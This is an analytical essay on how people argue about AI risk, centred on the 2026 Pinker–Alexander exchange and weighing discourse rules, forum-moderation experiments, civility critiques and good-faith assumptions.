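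A speaker can also use a label that implies an accusation they don't really mean. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira asked Steven Balik why he called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", and Balik said he thought Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air". Listeners who heard only the label would have come away with an accusation of terrorism, a much more serious charge than Balik was prepared to defend.

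### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

On 20 September Alexander told Pinker on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. According to Shapira, the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000. Whoever staked $5,000 would have needed an 83 per cent chance of winning to break even (5,000 / 6,000). But the audience was to vote on the winner, so the bet depended on who persuaded the audience.

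In another post that day, Alexander wrote more specifically that Pinker's main contributions to public discussion had been to dismiss people who worried about AI, or to boost others who dismissed them. By Alexander's account, the dismissals were that these people were afraid of AI only because they were male, that nobody could trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", that they were paranoid, and that people should laugh them out of the room.

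Pinker declined the challenge six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate and Pinker's side won. He thought bets should be about predictions that people can verify.

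He also apologized for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He said he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him names. But he stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

The letter also contained arguments, including Pinker's old one that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report, he admitted that he had underestimated language models and not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, liability and human control.

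Alexander replied soon afterwards. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one for a different reason. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He felt obliged to answer the arguments, so he said he would do that before impugning Pinker's honour.

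Alexander gives a substantial answer to the first argument, Pinker's usual one that intelligence is a set of mechanisms. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, so models that are better at one task tend to be better at the rest. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than people because some things are tall and others are wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

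The evidence supports his claim that it makes sense to call one model more intelligent than another. It doesn't show how far the improvement will go or what goals a more intelligent system would have. He partly acknowledges the first limit when he says the improvement will level off eventually.

Alexander also lists Pinker's past doubts about language models. This is fair, because it tests a way of thinking against what happened. But he presents Pinker's 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", as another case of Pinker thinking that AI would not become more intelligent. The remark is weaker evidence than he makes it sound, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect a great deal of improvement.

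On 23 November Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire" and uses "Really? Really?" as his first heading. He then quotes the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He writes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". He adds that their median forecasts were later. A hurried reader will still think the authors expected extinction in 2027, although the quoted passage puts the killing in mid-2030.

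*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire that awards points to Alexander and Pinker in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. It quotes Pinker calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points" and calling concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Alexander compared people who dismiss such suffering to surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic.

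| Kind of move | Alexander | Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about AI | Models that do better at one task tend to do better at others, so they can become more intelligent in general. | Intelligence is a set of mechanisms, and any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. |
| Charges of misrepresentation | Pinker says or boosts claims that the worried are paranoid, or afraid because they are male. | Alexander treats criticism of a claim as an attack on himself and misdescribes what Pinker has contributed. |
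| Reproach and ridicule | Pinker's writing is dishonourable, and it would be satisfying to watch him squirm. | Alexander's probabilities are moods, and concern for machines' suffering is depraved. |

Much of the personal quarrel depends on the difference between "us" and "you". Pinker denies calling Alexander paranoid. Alexander had complained about remarks on a whole group, some of them by other people whom Pinker had boosted, so both men could be right. To settle the matter, someone would have to go through the posts and separate what Pinker wrote from what he shared. Sharing an article doesn't commit a person to every sentence in it, but someone who keeps sharing articles that make the same personal attack bears some responsibility for spreading it.

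Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is sound, but calling an idea "preposterous" makes it harder to maintain. The word implies that the idea is too silly to need an answer, which reflects on the people who hold it. Using it is fair once the critic has answered the idea. Pinker does have an answer to the paperclip scenario, which is his objection to AIs with a single goal.

### Is it better to separate argument from reproach?

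Alexander's plan puts the arguments first and the opponent's failings afterwards, as C. S. Lewis recommended. This helpfully separates the two, so a reader can accept his case about general intelligence and still think he is being unfair to Pinker, or the reverse, and Pinker can answer either part. Alexander was also open about his anger, which is better than pretending that he wanted to learn when he wanted to humiliate someone.

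But he didn't quite follow the plan. He called Pinker's writing dishonourable in the introduction, so readers knew what he thought of Pinker before they reached the arguments. The taunt also spread further than the evidence, since Pinker used it as a heading in November. If the reproach had come only at the end, or in a separate post, Pinker would have had less reason to begin with it.

Some charges should stay with the argument they concern. If Alexander thinks Pinker has misstated an argument about AI, he should say so next to that argument, where readers can compare the two versions. A complaint about Pinker's honour, or about a post on somebody's lifestyle, can wait, because no claim about AI depends on it.

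By the end, the two men may have agreed more than it sounded. Robbins has her Ayn Rand say that both think the technology is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. The last point is doubtful, because her Rand also says Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Still, her complaint that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and hardly knows what they are arguing about is serious, because how calm someone is doesn't show whether he is right.

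### Lists of rules

Communities that argue about AI have tried to prevent such quarrels by writing down how their members should argue. Duncan Sabien's "Basics of Rationalist Discourse", posted on LessWrong in early 2023, asks people to distinguish what they observed from what they inferred, to say how confident they are, and to let others clarify or retract what they said. It also asks them not to confuse what someone said with what it seems to amount to. It demands the most care with claims about what is going on in another person's mind.

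Under that rule, Alexander could say that Pinker had shared a particular article. He would need much stronger evidence to say that Pinker had used "every other dirty attack he can think of", which implies that Pinker was looking for dirty attacks to use. Pinker would also have to be careful about writing that Alexander seemed to be defending his honour, though Alexander's reply largely confirmed it.

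Rob Bensinger published "Elements of Rationalist Discourse" soon afterwards. He wants people to answer arguments with counterarguments, never with violence or coercion, to avoid deception, and to let others assess a single claim without first settling everything connected with it. The forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, has a shorter set of norms, under which people should stay civil, not sneer and generally assume good faith.

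Zack M. Davis objected to the idea behind the lists, comparing them to a list of guidelines for "physicist motors". The advice might be sensible, but the name would be odd, because every working motor relies on the same laws of physics, whoever designed it. But jet engines and electric motors need different practical advice. Davis thinks that reasoning, similarly, works when it follows the laws that connect evidence with belief, and that a list of good manners is at most advice for applying those laws in one setting.

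A court illustrates Davis's point. The two lawyers don't try to agree on the truth, and each presents only the evidence that helps their client, yet this sometimes reveals more than a friendly conversation would. Sabien can reply that engineers use checklists even though the laws of physics are more fundamental, which is a good defence of having a list of rules. But Davis is right about how to use the list, because whether someone follows the rules doesn't settle whether they are right about AI. If a moderator finds a comment rude, they have a reason to ask for a rewrite, but the rudeness is no reason to think the comment's claim is false.

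### What happens when a forum posts its rules

In a field experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias tested whether announcing a community's rules changes behaviour. Working with a Reddit science forum that had 13 million subscribers, he randomly assigned 2,190 discussions to appear with or without an announcement of the rules at the top. The announcement raised the share of newcomers who followed the rules by more than 8 percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70 per cent on average.

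The second result is more surprising, because a list of prohibitions might put people off. Matias suggests that visible rules reassure people who would otherwise stay away for fear of harassment. If so, a forum with no rules favors rude people, because it loses some of those who dislike abuse.

The forum's rules in the experiment also forbade jokes and off-topic remarks, so better compliance doesn't mean that insults fell by the same amount. Newcomers to a science forum may also be easier to influence than people who have argued about AI for ten years. Matias measured behaviour, not whether anyone understood the science better.

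Twitter later tried a more direct method, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico described in 2022. The company asked some users to reconsider when they were about to post something that looked offensive. Those users posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than a control group. The effect was small, but the prompt cost almost nothing and left people free to post what they liked.

### The case against civility

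Civility rules can protect people who already have power. A company can employ press officers to word a misleading statement politely, while an employee who has just resigned in alarm may write that his former bosses are gambling with everyone's lives. A moderator who judged only by tone would remove the employee's post and leave the misleading statement up. A strict ban on calling people reckless would have prohibited both Coxon's resignation post and Pinker's letter, since Pinker said much the same about how companies release their products.

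A community can also punish a critic without breaking any rule of politeness, as some AI researchers did when they avoided having lunch with Hubert Dreyfus.

Another objection is that rules about tone burden outsiders most, because insiders decide what sounds rude. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that programs trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. The programs had learned from the judgements of people, many of whom presumably didn't know how speakers of the dialect use certain words. Something similar could easily happen in the AI dispute. A security researcher used to the bluntness of X might quickly break a rule on LessWrong, while a regular could express the same contempt in careful language without being penalized.

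Politeness can hide dishonesty. Misquoting an opponent courteously does more damage than quoting him accurately and then swearing at him. If moderators act only on the swearing, people learn that they can misquote others as long as they stay polite.

These objections are strongest against rules that treat tone as the main problem. They don't show that insults are harmless, and the experiments on rude comments suggest that insults polarize readers without informing them. The objections also support rules against misquotation, since people who are powerful or polite misquote others too. A forum could reasonably let members call a company reckless, as long as they say what it did.

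### Good faith as a policy

Davis went further in his August 2023 post "Assume Bad Faith". He takes bad faith to mean that someone's stated reasons differ from their real ones. He thinks this is very common, and that people often don't notice it in themselves. Assuming good faith would therefore often mean assuming something false. He would rather people either answer the argument, whatever they suspect about its author, or discuss the suspected motive openly.

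This is less alarming than the title, and in practice it is close to Sabien's rule of behaving as if the other person were trying to find the truth. People can do that without believing it. For example, a sceptic can suspect a researcher's motives and still check the experiment.

Assuming good faith works less well for testimony, such as a company's account of an accident, because it means accepting the account, which may do harm if the account is false. Asking for the records is better than simply trusting the company or accusing it of dishonesty, and an honest company shouldn't object to the request.

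A suspicion of bad faith is more useful when it yields a prediction. After the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the journalist Robert Wright told Shapira that he thought the purpose was to let Republican candidates say they were dealing with AI. He guessed that the investigation wouldn't finish before the election and that probably nothing would come of it. The guess about timing is a weak test of his suspicion, because a sincere investigation would also take more than a few weeks. The commission's later actions are a better test, though even honest investigators sometimes find no reason to act.

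People who want AI regulated face the same choice with their political opponents. Some opponents, like LeCun, say they fear central control of a technology that everyone will depend on. Others receive money from companies that regulation would affect, and some of them may also believe the argument. Campaigners can answer the claim that a law would entrench large companies without knowing their opponents' motives, because they can examine who would have to pay for compliance. But they would be foolish to reveal their minimum demands to a lobbyist just because he seemed sincere.

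Campaigners who treat all opponents as enemies also miss chances to persuade some of them. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed out of a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, the political group tied to the industry. Whatever his reasons, his decision shows that people on the other side can change what they do. Campaigners who had decided that no donor could be persuaded would have had no reason to talk to him.

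### Different rules for different places

A forum can set the strictest rules, because its moderators can enforce them and members' words stay on the page. It could require anyone who accuses another member of misconduct to link to the evidence and quote the exact words. Moderators could move disputes about conduct to a separate thread and return valuable but insulting comments to their authors for rewriting. To protect outsiders, they could publish their decisions and periodically check whether they forgive well-known members for things they punish in newcomers.

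Organizers of a public debate have only an hour or two and an audience that came partly to see a fight. They could still have each speaker begin by summarizing the other's position, and let the opponent correct the summary before the argument starts. They could also ask for quotations in advance so that someone can check them. An audience vote shouldn't decide a bet about who is right. Pinker and Alexander avoided the worst problems of a live debate by writing, but Pinker's second reply takes nearly an hour to read. A limit of 2,000 words each and an agreed list of questions would have given readers a better chance of following the dispute.

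Lobbying campaigns have no moderator, and a rule that only one side follows may help the other. The law can require political groups to disclose their donors, and it gives people some protection against defamation. Beyond that, campaigners can adopt rules for themselves, such as disclosing their own funding before they attack anyone else's and correcting false accusations as prominently as they made them.

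Accusations of disloyalty need particular care. Wright has accused the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. Sanders did bring Chinese and American computer scientists together to warn about AI. But anyone seeking an international agreement would have to talk to Chinese scientists, so the meeting is hardly evidence that he serves China. To support the charge, his opponents would need to show that he did something an honest treaty advocate would be unlikely to do, such as taking instructions or money from the Chinese government.
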